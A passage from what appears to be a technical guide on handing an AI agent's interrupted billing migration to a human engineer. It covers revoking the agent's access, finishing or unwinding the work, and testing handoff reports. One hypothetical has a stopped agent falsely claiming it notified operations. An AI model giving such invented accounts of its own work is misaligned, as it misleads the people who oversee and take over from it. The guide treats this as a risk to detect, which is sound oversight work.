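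All the doctors who answered a survey nevertheless said that the program had improved handoffs, so a company shouldn't judge its reports by satisfaction alone. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch at a hospital that tried a written I-PASS tool without the full training. In a survey, 79% of the staff who responded were satisfied with shift handoffs, but staff used the tool only 45% of the time and stopped when the pilot ended.

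In interviews, the staff objected to writing notes on every stable patient and suspected that the night team didn't read them. Several preferred chat messages because the sender could tell that the message had arrived. This is a reason for a handoff report to ask the receiver to confirm a few dangerous points instead of all 187 changes.

### Accepting the billing task

In the settings that Patterson and colleagues studied, the outgoing person stayed responsible for the work until the briefing was over. A company can't leave an agent responsible in that sense, so before the run it should name a person, such as the manager who requested the migration, to be responsible until somebody accepts the work.

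Suppose the engineer on call answers at 18:20. The transfer could then go like this:

1. She reads the report, starting with the midnight deadline.
2. She checks the live systems herself. She confirms that the renewal job is still paused, looks again for customer 47's credit, and sees whether finance has approved any of the five accounts.
3. She asks questions, of the manager, the billing team or the model.
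4. She restates the plan in her own words.
5. She explicitly accepts, and the harness records her name, the time, the version of the report and what she has accepted.
6. The harness ends the agent's write access, confirms that none of its calls or background processes are still running, and tells her that she can start.

Her restatement might read:

> I'm taking over the whole migration. I'll restart the renewal job tonight without customer 47. I won't issue that customer's credit again until the billing team tells me what happened to the first request. Accounts 52, 61, 77, 90 and 104 stay on the old plan until finance approves them. The other 68 can wait until I've spoken to the manager tomorrow.

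Typing this takes a minute or two, but it reveals misunderstandings that a click on "Accept" would hide. If she leaves out account 90, the harness can flag it before she continues. A program can easily check account numbers and deadlines against the report. It is worse at judging whether "the billing team tells me" means the same as reliable confirmation, so if a colleague is available, they should also read the restatement.

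The engineer may not be able to accept everything. If she can restart jobs but has no access to the billing system, she can accept only the renewal job, and the manager stays responsible for the rest. She can also refuse. The record should show which parts still have no receiver, and the harness should keep calling people about them.

Sometimes the transfer should wait. In all four settings that Patterson and colleagues studied, staff finished short critical activities before handing over. In mission control, one transfer took several hours longer than usual because nobody had diagnosed a fault in a power unit. In the billing task, someone who answers at 23:44 should let the harness finish its planned restart of the job at 23:45, then take responsibility for what remains.

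### Ending the agent's write access

The harness has blocked the billing agent's calls since 16:10, but the agent's credential for the billing system remains valid until somebody revokes it. Another program with the credential could still change accounts, and so could the agent if somebody restarted it by mistake. An agent that kept doing permitted work while waiting for an approval would still be making changes when the engineer accepted the handoff.

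The agent's access should therefore end before the engineer starts, because otherwise both could work on the same customer. This order leaves a few seconds in which nobody can change anything, but that does no harm here. The harness should also revoke any other credentials the agent created and cancel its scheduled jobs, unless the report lists them to be kept.

The engineer also has to decide whether to keep the 23:45 fallback, because it belongs to the harness and stays active after the agent's access ends. She can leave it in place in case she can't restart the job. If she cancels it, meeting the report's deadline depends on her alone, and the harness should notify her of that.

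People in control rooms use physical signs to show who is in charge. At the nuclear plants, the incoming operator took the outgoing one's seat. An ambulance dispatcher told the researchers that plugging in one's headphones before the other person has handed over is "almost insulting", because it signals taking over. An AI agent has no seat to give up, but the engineer's name at the top of the report and in the team's chat channel can show who is in charge.

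Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a comparable practice for computer failures, where an incident commander coordinates the response. Before going home, the commander briefs a successor, by phone or video call if the successor is elsewhere, and then says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" The commander stays on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges the handoff, and everyone else working on the incident learns who is in charge.

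The billing procedure copies the explicit question, the firm answer and the announcement. It adds the restatement because "okay" shows that the successor has agreed to take over, but not what they have understood. Google's commander can judge the successor's understanding during the conversation, but the harness can't.

Google also advises that only the operations team should change the system during an incident. In its invented example of a badly managed failure, a well-meaning colleague makes a change without telling the engineer in charge, and the remaining servers go down. A support worker who sees customer 47's missing credit could do similar damage by issuing it. Whoever makes the announcement should therefore ask everyone who can change the affected accounts to go through the engineer. In the chapter, Google says it has reduced its recovery times by planning and practising incident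 management, but it gives no figures and no separate test of the handoff.

### Questions after the stop

Patterson and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, nobody could reach the outgoing person once the briefing was over. In mission control, the two shifts overlapped for an hour so the outgoing controller could correct misunderstandings. At Texas City, the man who had filled the tower left before the day shift arrived.

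If the harness has saved the text the model was working from, the engineer can still question a stopped agent at any hour. The harness should load a copy, so that her questions don't alter the original, and give the model no tools that can change anything. It can let the model search the action record. Without the saved text, another model can answer only from that record.

The model may also invent an answer, because an agent's account of its own work is unreliable and a direct question may push it to fill a gap. Suppose the engineer asks whether anyone in operations knows about the paused job, and the model falsely replies that it notified them at 15:00. She might then assume that a colleague is dealing with it. If the harness requires the model to cite an entry in the action record for every claim about what it did, she will find that no such message exists.

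The wording of her questions matters too. "You told operations, didn't you?" encourages the model to say yes, while "Which messages did you send about the renewal job?" asks for something she can look up. "I have no record of that" should be an acceptable reply, and the harness can include this in the model's instructions. Asking the model "Do you know that for sure?" is a weaker test than it was between two controllers, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first and may be equally wrong.

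The engineer should take most questions to sources other than the model. The engineer can answer most questions of fact from the live system and the action record, and only the manager can say whether the 68 customers have to move this week. The model is then needed only to explain its choices and point to the relevant entries. Wilkinson and Lardner reproduce a checklist that allows for this arrangement by suggesting that a phone number, an email address or a third party be ready for questions when people can't meet face to face. The report should name such a contact for finance, the billing team and the original request, so that the model isn't the only one available to answer.

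Each answer from the model needs a provenance label too, for example "agent, 18:32, in reply to a question, no matching entry".

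## Resuming the work or unwinding it

The engineer has accepted the billing task, and the agent can no longer change anything. She can finish the migration, unwind it, or keep the partial result and tidy it up. Before choosing, she has to determine the unknown outcome and what has changed since 16:10, because either could rule out an option.

### Two checks before the choice

She first checks whether customer 47's credit went through, because every option depends on it. If it did, she can finish the work without issuing another, but she needs a debit to cancel it if she unwinds the work. If it didn't, she has to issue the credit to finish, and she has nothing to reverse if she unwinds.

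*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly agents cope with this kind of doubt. Each simulated office task was run twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was that the change took effect but the reply was lost. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, they completed only 46.7% of the matching runs with a lost reply. When the harness simply repeated the call, 53.3% of runs ended with a duplicate change. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse with simple repetition, recovering in 21.5% of cases.

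On four multi-step tasks, the commercial models recovered from a lost reply in 75.0% of cases when the harness queried the system before repeating a step, compared with 43.1% when it repeated the step blindly. The researchers added the querying method after their main study. A fault halfway through a step was much harder to repair. Blind repetition never worked, and querying first worked in 25.9% of cases, all in one task where the query showed that a new cloud service already existed. In another task, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the next attempt. In a third, the query did not show a half-finished upload.

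The engineer should ask the billing team whether a credit can be half-finished. If the billing system books the €18.40 and then adjusts the next invoice separately, she has to check both the booking and the invoice.

Next, she searches for changes made to the 120 accounts since the agent stopped. Suppose customer 23 phoned at 16:50 and a colleague added three users to the new subscription. This doesn't affect finishing the work, but unwinding customer 23 would now remove users the customer asked for.

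### What decides the choice

The engineer should ask early whether the original request was sound. If the manager chose the wrong price list, every further step adds to the damage, and completing the job flawlessly would do the most. Software that continues unfinished work may not check this. The method Deng and colleagues propose, for example, preserves earlier commitments without reconsidering whether they were desirable. If the engineer can't reach the manager tonight, she should avoid anything that would be hard to reverse.

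How much she can reverse depends on the kind of action. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). The billing examples below are not from their paper.

| Class | Meaning | Example in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up a price |
| Restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state, and nobody outside has seen the change | Editing a private list of customers to move |
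| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Issuing a credit, which a debit can offset |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Cancelling a special price that only the sales director can grant again |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a customer |

Their draft register covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that can change something, it lists 115 as irreversible. These labels are rough. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with the register on only 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than the register did.

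Deadlines can close off an option while the engineer is still deciding. Tonight's renewal job will charge the new price to any migrated customer whose renewal is due. If she unwinds the migration tomorrow, she will also have to refund the difference. She could avoid the refunds by leaving those customers out of tonight's run, but their renewals would be late.

Where she can safely stop depends on which steps rely on each other. The four steps for one customer belong together because the email announces a plan that the other three put in place. One customer's steps don't rely on another's, so she can treat each customer separately. But if the new price required at least 100 customers to join, stopping at 47 would break the terms for everyone who had already moved.

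She also has to judge how much harm the mixed state does. The two plans can probably coexist for a week if support staff can see which one each customer is on. If the old plan closes at the end of the month, she has to finish or undo the work before then.

### Sagas and their compensating actions

The standard method for unwinding a long task comes from databases. A long transaction can lock records for hours and delay everyone else who needs them. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, so that other people's work can run in between. If the sequence stops partway, compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

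If *T*₁ to *Tₙ* are the steps and *C*₁ to *Cₙ* their compensating actions, a saga that stops after step *j* runs like this:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensating actions run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For a customer who has completed all four billing steps, the plan would be:

| Original step | Compensating action | Place when unwinding |
|---|---|---|
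| 1. Create the new subscription | Cancel it | Third |
| 2. Cancel the old subscription | Restore it at the old price | Second |
| 3. Issue the credit | Debit the same amount | First |
| 4. Send the email | Send a correction | Last |

With this order, the customer always has at least one subscription. If the engineer cancelled the new subscription first and then failed to restore the old one, the customer would have none. The correction email is an exception to the reverse order, because it should go out only once its contents are true.

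The renewal job is another exception. The agent paused it before doing anything else, so strict reverse order would restart it last. But unwinding 47 customers may take until after midnight. The engineer should restart the job before midnight and exclude any customer who is partway through.

A compensating action doesn't have to restore the exact earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes actions ranging from traditional undo to those designed for one application. For example, when a credit reverses a debit, the customer's balance is correct again, but the statement shows two new entries.

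### Undo systems for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives existing agents a way to undo completed actions without changing their code. In its example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then prompts a language model for an alternative. If neither works, RAC goes through the log in reverse and calls the tool that undoes each action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", using the booking reference from the logged reply.

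RAC looks for these pairs in the tools' own descriptions, then in definitions from the developer, and uses a language model only as a last resort. *SagaLLM* (2025) also runs compensating transactions, ordered by a dependency graph, but Perera and colleagues say it relies on a language model to find the compensating actions and their inputs. They report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 times, and sometimes more than eight times, better in both speed and token use than recovery methods that depend on a language model.

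RAC could do harm if applied unchanged to the billing task. A timeout looks like a temporary fault, so RAC might send customer 47's credit again before anyone had checked whether the first one had gone through. If the retry and the alternative both failed, it would roll back everything in the log, which could mean undoing the work for 46 finished customers. It also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action, so it would skip the emails, which are the hardest effects to repair. Perera and colleagues describe this assumption as a simplification that may need further work.

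*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts an agent's actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group. It also warns that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

*Planarian* (2026), which presents a system for managing the state of an agent's environment, argues that users, harnesses and agents should all be able to start an undo. After a handoff, the agent should lose this ability along with its other access, or it could reverse work the engineer has decided to keep.

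### Effects that other people have seen

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody recorded that state in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The 46 emails fail the last condition. A customer may have read the email, shown it to their accounts department and cancelled a competing service. The company can send a correction, but that won't undo decisions customers made before receiving it. If the migration was a mistake, honouring the new plan for these 46 customers may be cheaper and fairer than moving them back.

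The same problem arises without emails, because other work can run between a saga's steps and use their results. For example, the colleague who added customer 23's three extra users saw an ordinary subscription and had no reason to expect that it might disappear.

### Compensating actions that fail

Each reversal is a new call that can time out like any other. In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensating action that fails, and the user gets an error report. If that happened after 60 of the billing reversals, the company would have a half-finished rollback as well as a half-finished original job.

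The engineer can limit the damage by finishing all of one customer's reversals before starting on the next customer, so that a failure leaves only one account in doubt. She should also send the reversals through the harness. Each debit then gets its own entry in the action record, with an idempotency key and an outcome, so somebody else could take over from her.

She may also lack the authority to reverse the agent's actions. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, treats any compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own permission. The permission that let the agent issue credits doesn't automatically let the engineer debit accounts. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measured how well agents' effects can be rolled back after the authority behind them has lapsed, as it normally has after a handoff.

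There is little evidence on how often compensation itself fails. *UndoBench* includes faults during compensation as a category, but Sah and colleagues did not test it. They also left sagas out of their comparison because the agents had no reversing actions registered in advance.

### Backups that erase later work

Restoring the billing database from a 16:00 backup would unwind the migration, possibly faster than any other method, but it would also erase every payment and address change customers have made since, including those of customers who had nothing to do with the migration.

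Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, and in some cases another person's edit followed. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, with four versions of the file each time:

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
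| In another paragraph | Later work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

Restoring the saved file destroyed later work in all eight cases that had any. The two more careful methods never did, though they sometimes left the decision to a person.

Databases and version histories showed the same weakness. Deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its starting state but also destroyed a row that somebody had since added to the table. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, going back one version removed a colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's in place. The tests were small and artificial, and no two people wrote at the same moment, so they show that these losses can happen but not how often.

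A test that compares the restored data with the original would count some of these losses as successes. After unwinding, the engineer therefore has to check both that the agent's change is gone and that later legitimate changes are still there.

One of the database tests suggests a safer way to unwind. The software reversed an update only if the row still held the value that the agent had written. When somebody had changed that row in the meantime, the reversal did nothing and the newer value survived. For the billing task, the rule would be:

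reverse a change only if current value = value the agent wrote

If customer 23's subscription had one user when the agent created it and has four now, the harness skips the account and lists it for the engineer. For this to work, the action record must contain the values before and after each change. The rule can still fail if someone edits the account between the check and the reversal, unless the billing system performs both as a single operation.

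### Continuing without starting again

If the engineer decides to finish, she may give the remaining 272 permitted steps to another agent. Deng and colleagues designed their method for handoffs from one model to another.

In the invoice example, the user's choice of invoice is fixed at confirmation, before any money moves. The payment is a realised effect, and the unsent receipt is an open obligation.

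Suppose the successor proposes two steps, to check the payment's status and to report success. Both are harmless, so a program that inspects one call at a time would allow them. Neither step mentions the receipt, and nothing in the proposal shows that a third step is missing. An omission becomes visible only against a list from another source, which is why Deng and colleagues' software freezes its own list first. It then requires

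cov(*H*) = *O*

where *H* is the whole plan, cov(*H*) is the set of obligations its steps would fulfil, and *O* is the list. Here *O* contains the receipt and cov(*H*) is empty, so the software rejects the plan.

The software checks for missing receipts before the first live change, because a check at the end might come after the agent has taken steps that nobody can reverse. Where possible, the successor first tries its plan on an isolated copy of the systems. Identifiers from the copy may not match the real ones, so the software replaces them with values from live replies as the plan runs. If a call fails after a live change, the attempt ends, and any new attempt needs a new list based on the new state.

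The researchers tested the method on five sets of simulated tasks, such as retail and airline customer service. A cheaper model began each task, and a stronger one could take over. The table compares the results with those from using the stronger model throughout.

| Cheaper model, then stronger model | Difference in average score | Cost relative to the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, then GPT-5.5 | +1.2 points | 34.6% |
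| GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.9 points | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.4 points | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.5 points | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | −5.0 points | 57.4% |

The first pair scored 70.8% on average, against 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. Deng and colleagues fairly call this comparable quality, since the first pair did better on four collections and worse on the fifth. The last pair's results show that a poor start can keep hurting performance. The first pair's scores ranged from 31.0% to 93.8% across collections, so a method that matches a strong model on average can still fail often on some of them.

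The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time, using the first pair:

| How the successor took over | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continued directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the list of fixed and open items | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a complete plan as well | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the plan checked and live evidence required | 70.8% | $38.80 |

A direct handoff without this help scored 10.7 points below GPT-5.5, the stronger model, doing the whole task alone. The handoff list recovered about three of those points. The largest gain came from checking the plan and requiring evidence, which suggests that a good handoff list needs someone or something to enforce it. These averages include tasks without a handoff, since GPT-5.5 took over in only 59.6% of tasks on average.

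In one audit, the software listed 62 of 68 lasting changes and correctly recorded all 50 confirmed choices. Comparing a plan with that list can't reveal the six missing changes, because a plan can cover everything on an incomplete list. The software rejected 43 plans, 25 of them for leaving out an obligation, and only two of the 43 rejections were unnecessary.

No person took over in any of these tests, so the scores and savings don't predict how the engineer would do. The reasoning about omissions applies to her too, because she could read a sensible plan from the agent and not notice that it omits the renewal job. This is another reason for the report to list the obligations before the agent's suggestions.

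### The billing task, three ways

The engineer's options now look like this:

| | Finish | Unwind | Keep the partial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work she can start now | 272 steps for 68 customers | 140 reversals | None beyond customer 47 |
| Work that has to wait | 20 steps, until finance approves | None | None, unless the migration resumes |
| Customer 47's credit | Issue it if a lookup shows it never arrived | Reverse it if it arrived, which makes 141 reversals | Issue it if a lookup shows it never arrived |
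| Emails | One to customer 47, once the credit is settled | 46 that nobody can withdraw, so 46 corrections | One to customer 47, once the credit is settled |
| Renewal job | Restart by midnight | Restart by midnight | Restart by midnight |
| Main thing she needs from the record | What not to repeat | Old prices, subscription numbers and credit references | Which customers are on which plan |

The 140 reversals consist of 47 new subscriptions to cancel, 47 old ones to restore and 46 credits to debit:

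47 + 47 + 46 = 140

Unwinding takes about half as many steps as finishing, but they are harder. The forward steps are routine, and an agent can probably do most of them. Each reversal requires the customer's old price, some may need approval, and the 46 corrections will prompt phone calls. Finishing is the better choice if the manager still wants the migration and the timeout was a temporary fault.

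Keeping the partial result is the best choice for tonight, since the manager isn't available until tomorrow, and the engineer can still finish or undo the migration then. She restarts the renewal job without customer 47, leaves the 73 others on the old plan, and tells support that both plans are in use. If she has any reason to doubt the request, she can also leave the migrated customers whose renewals are due tonight out of the job.

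She can also mix the options. If the manager cancels the migration, she might unwind most of the first 46 but leave customer 23 on the new plan with the three extra users. Customer 47 would be the easiest to unwind because no email has gone out.

All of this relies on one line in the handoff report, under the heading about customer 47's credit:

> The agent sent the request at 16:09:30 and got no reply (record).

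Suppose the report omitted that entry. It would still list 47 cancellations and 46 credits, and include the instruction to settle customer 47's credit before midnight. The engineer would check the account, find no credit, reasonably conclude that the agent had stopped before issuing it, and issue €18.40 by hand. Her request would have a different idempotency key, or none, so the billing system would treat it as new. If the agent's request was delayed and took effect at 19:00, customer 47 would be credited twice, for a total of €36.80.

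The same omission would cause a different error if she unwound the work. She would reverse the 46 credits on the list and restore customer 47's old subscription. If the first request then took effect, the customer would be back on the old plan with a credit that nobody was looking for.

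## Testing a handoff before relying on it

A company can catch a missing entry, like the one for customer 47's credit, by deliberately stopping the agent in a copy of its systems. In a stop-point test, the company kills the agent at chosen moments and compares each report with what really happened. In a receiver test, it gives the report to someone who hasn't seen the run and measures what that person can do with it.

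### Fifteen stops

The billing agent makes five kinds of call that change something. The tester stops each kind after the harness writes the intent, after the effect but before the harness writes the outcome, and after it writes the outcome:

5 kinds of call × 3 stop points = 15 runs

The middle point may last only milliseconds, so killing the agent at random would rarely hit it. The tester needs a version of the harness that ends its own process at a chosen point. Ending only the model's process would not work, because the harness would still write the outcome. After each kill, a restarted harness queries the systems and builds the report from whatever reached storage.

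The pause happens before customer 1, and the tester can try the other four calls on customer 47. A correct report would then contain:

| Call | After the intent | After the effect, before the outcome | After the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the renewal job | Pause unknown; job still active at the last check; look again before midnight | Job paused, found by a check; restart by midnight | Pause confirmed; restart by midnight |
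| Create the new subscription | Creation unknown; only the old subscription visible; do not create another yet | Two subscriptions, found by a check; settle this before tonight's run | Creation confirmed; two subscriptions; settle this before tonight's run |
| Cancel the old subscription | Cancellation unknown; both subscriptions visible | Old subscription gone, found by a check; old price saved; credit and email owed | Cancellation confirmed; old price saved; credit and email owed |
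| Issue the credit | Credit unknown; none visible; do not issue it again yet | One credit, found by a check, with its reference number; email owed | Credit confirmed; email owed |
| Send the email | Email unknown; none in the mail server's records; do not resend yet | One email sent, found by a check; nobody can recall it | All four steps confirmed; do not repeat them |

The five blocked accounts should appear in all 15 reports, and the midnight restart should appear in every report except the one where the pause never took effect.

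The first two stop points leave identical records, so reports written before any query should also be identical, apart from the times. If one report calls the credit "failed" and the other calls it "issued", the software is reporting outcomes that the records don't establish. It is also worth adding a sixteenth run in which the tester delays the credit request so that it takes effect only after the check. This run should produce the same report as a stop after the intent, and any report that says the credit is permanently missing fails.

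The tester should decide which stops to test before reading any reports. KC and Budathoki ran every stop point that their rules detected instead of selecting the promising ones. The tester also needs rules for scoring vague answers. Bishop and colleagues gave half credit when a report mentioned that a patient needed medicine but didn't name it. That seems too generous when the receiver has a deadline, because someone who reads "restart a background job" still has to find out which job.

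### Giving the report to a stranger

For the receiver test, the company picks someone who could get the call, such as an engineer from the on-call rota. The tester sets the copied systems to their state when the agent stopped, sends that person the alert and the report, and gives no other help. Each run needs a new person, since anyone who has done it once already knows about the renewal job.

| Measure | What to count |
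|---|---|
| Time to the first correct action | Minutes from opening the alert to the first change that fulfils an obligation and breaks no blocker; logging in and running queries don't count |
| False beliefs about the state | Wrong answers to questions about the systems, and errors in the restated plan |
| Repeated side effects | Second credits, emails or subscriptions in the test systems' own records |
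| Missed obligations | Duties still open at their deadline or at the end of the session |
| Forbidden actions | Attempts to do something a blocker rules out, including attempts that an account hold stops |
| Questions the report could not answer | Everything the receiver had to ask or look up elsewhere, and whether anyone could answer it |

AWS advises companies to monitor how long handoffs take, how completely context is transferred and how often handoffs succeed. Time alone is misleading, because the fastest receiver may be the one who moves all 73 customers. In *Omo*, Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) plan a study that avoids this problem. Participants returning to an agent's work will have to say what the agent was asked to do, describe what it changed and choose a sensible next step before their return counts as correct. The researchers will count unsafe instructions separately.

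The end state also needs two checks. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, accept a task as done only when

(observed ⊨ desired) ∧ (observed ⊨ preserved)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". In the billing task, the desired state tonight is an active renewal job that leaves out customer 47. The preserved state includes the five accounts on the old plan and customer 23's three extra users. A receiver who restored last night's backup could meet the first condition and badly fail the second.

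### Freezing the task to ask questions

A receiver's actions reveal only some of what they believe. Someone who mistakenly thinks customer 47 already has the credit may do nothing wrong in an hour-long session. Researchers who study pilots and drivers find such errors with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They pause a simulation, hide the displays, and ask what is happening, what it means, and what will happen next. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for example, participants in a flight simulator had to turn away from the displays to answer.

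For the billing task, the tester could blank the screen, including the report, and ask:

- Is the renewal job running or paused? (present state)
- May you issue customer 47's credit now, and why or why not? (meaning)
- What will happen at midnight if nobody does anything? (what comes next)

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be relevant and clear, and each answer should be easy to mark as right or wrong. Asking questions at random times also detects more differences than asking them all at the end. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* notes that writing the questions requires knowing the events in advance, which the tester does here, having chosen them.

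SAGAT has a good record. The review *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites an analysis of 152 studies in which SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions 85.5% of the time. In the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real pauses and enough participants, the figure was 94%. Some of the other studies asked their questions only at the end or merged all the answers into one score.

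A question can give away its answer. "Which five accounts are blocked?" would alert a receiver who had missed the blocker, so "Which accounts may you move tonight?" is safer. A few receivers should work without pauses, for comparison. Hiding the report also makes the questions a test of memory. That is fair for the midnight deadline, which receivers should have in mind, but not for a reference number, which they could look up in real work. For details like that, the tester can use the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which receivers answer questions while the work continues.

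A handoff test needs to measure both how well the person taking over understands the situation and how well they act, because someone can answer questions about the situation correctly and still act wrongly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

### What ratings can show

Asking receivers what they thought of the handoff takes less effort. The Handover Evaluation Scale has 14 questions covering the quality of information, interaction and support, and efficiency. Bishop and colleagues explain that it measures how people perceive an organisation's handovers in general and was not designed to compare individual reports. It could show that engineers find the billing reports tiring or have nobody to ask, which matters because people stop using forms they dislike. But a receiver who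 has never heard of the renewal job won't notice that a report omitted it, so the scale can't detect that omission.

Self-ratings of awareness have a similar weakness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) cites a direct comparison in which SAGAT measured what operators knew, while a self-rated scale was more closely related to their confidence and their opinion of their own performance.

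Confidence is still worth recording next to each set of answers, because the gap between the two shows who is likely to act on a false belief without checking:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are correct

### People have barely been tested

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which people resumed an AI agent's unfinished work from a handoff report. One may exist elsewhere, but the measures above remain untested for this purpose.

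Yang and colleagues came closest to testing a handoff. Their 37 participants watched replays of an agent working across applications such as a calendar and a messaging program. After a scripted disturbance, such as a colleague's conflicting edit, participants had to step in and correct some values while leaving others alone. Each participant used both a chat interface and a screen that showed the desired, protected and observed values side by side.

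In some trials, participants rated their confidence and then answered three questions, such as which changes had already taken effect. With the chat interface, confidence averaged 70.8%, but only 9 of 20 sets of answers (45.0%) were entirely correct. With the side-by-side screen, confidence averaged 70.4%, and 12 of 21 sets (57.1%) were entirely correct. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but both groups were too confident.

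Participants also trusted the agent more with the side-by-side screen, at 5.54 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.36. Yet 18 of 35 scored interventions succeeded with each interface. It is tempting to conclude that the new screen raised trust without improving results, but the data can't support this. Of the 37 participants, 18 succeeded only with one interface, 18 only with the other, one with neither, and nobody with both. If the two results were unrelated, about nine people should have succeeded with both:

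37 × (18 ÷ 37) × (18 ÷ 37) ≈ 9

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to individual behaviour, but a skilled person would tend to succeed twice. The study's design, such as how tasks were assigned, seems a likelier cause. The researchers treat the equal rates as a check on the set-up, not as a finding.

Other studies cover related situations. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people stepped in while an agent was still running, for example when it was stuck in a loop. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) had people review an agent's run and then do a related task instead of the unfinished one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people how they would recover from failures but didn't observe them doing it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) held the stop point fixed, as a good receiver test should, but its receivers were models.

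### A good ending can hide a bad report

A good result in a test doesn't prove that the report helped. If a receiver restarts the renewal job at 18:40 and everything ends well, she may have read about the job in the report, or she may check the scheduler every evening out of habit. In the second case, the result would have been the same if the report had left the job out. KC and Budathoki make this point about models, noting that a strong successor can solve a task without any account of earlier work by reconstructing what was done.

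Easy cases also inflate the score. Many of the tasks the successor models solved already had working code at the interruption. Where work remained, models given only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6% of the tasks. A company should likewise report separate results for stops after which something could still go wrong. It should also switch off the 23:45 fallback during the test, or at least record when it was needed, because otherwise the harness will step in whenever a receiver forgets the job.

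A report may also contain every fact from the stop-point test and still not help someone who reads only half of it on a phone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people checking an agent's work often verified the parts that were easy to judge, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Some believed they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't. The tester can interrupt some receivers after two minutes, or tell them they have ten minutes before another call. If these receivers overlook the blocked accounts and the others don't, the report contains the facts but puts them in the wrong place or explains them at too much length.

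### Planting errors

A receiver who never checks the report will still do well if the report is right, so the tester plants a false statement in some copies to see whether people check. In one session of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' aquarium and shopping tasks, the agent's log listed three items added to a cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

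Useful errors for the billing report include:

- "The renewal job is active (check, 17:31)", when it is paused
- 46 credits listed, when one of them is missing from the billing system
- account 90 left out of the blocked list, though the approval system still shows it as unapproved

Each of these claims is false, but one query can disprove it. The harness should log the receiver's queries, because someone who restarts the job without checking may just have been lucky. Some receivers should get a correct report. Otherwise, a person who distrusts everything would get a perfect score while spending two hours on a 20-minute task.

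Such a test will probably overstate how often people catch errors in real handoffs. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants knew that their job was to judge them. An engineer who has received 30 accurate reports has less reason to look for errors. The tester should therefore plant few errors, only in the test copy, and tell participants about them afterwards.

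### Proposed acceptance criteria

AWS gives no thresholds for its measures, so the figures below are proposals, not established standards. A company should adjust them to the harm an error could do. The low-stakes example is an agent that sorts a team's backed-up draft documents into folders.

| Criterion | Low stakes: sorting drafts (proposal) | High stakes: billing migration (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
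| Stop-point runs | Three stops of the commonest call; no unknown outcome reported as done or failed | All 15 runs and the delayed request, three times each, without an error |
| Receivers | 3 | 10, at least 3 of them interrupted |
| First correct action | Within an hour for most receivers | Renewal job restarted within an hour by every receiver |
| False beliefs | None about deleted files | None about deadlines, blockers or unknown outcomes |
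| Repeated side effects | Acceptable if the receiver can reverse them in minutes | None |
| Missed obligations | One at most, without a deadline | None |
| Forbidden actions | None | None, including blocked attempts |
| Unanswered questions | Fix the commonest one | None about urgent matters; a named contact for the rest |
| Planted errors | Not required | 9 of 10 receivers notice an urgent one before acting on it |

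Ten receivers without a forbidden action are weaker evidence than they seem. If 26% of all possible receivers would move a blocked account, there would still be about a 5% chance that ten people picked at random all avoided it:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

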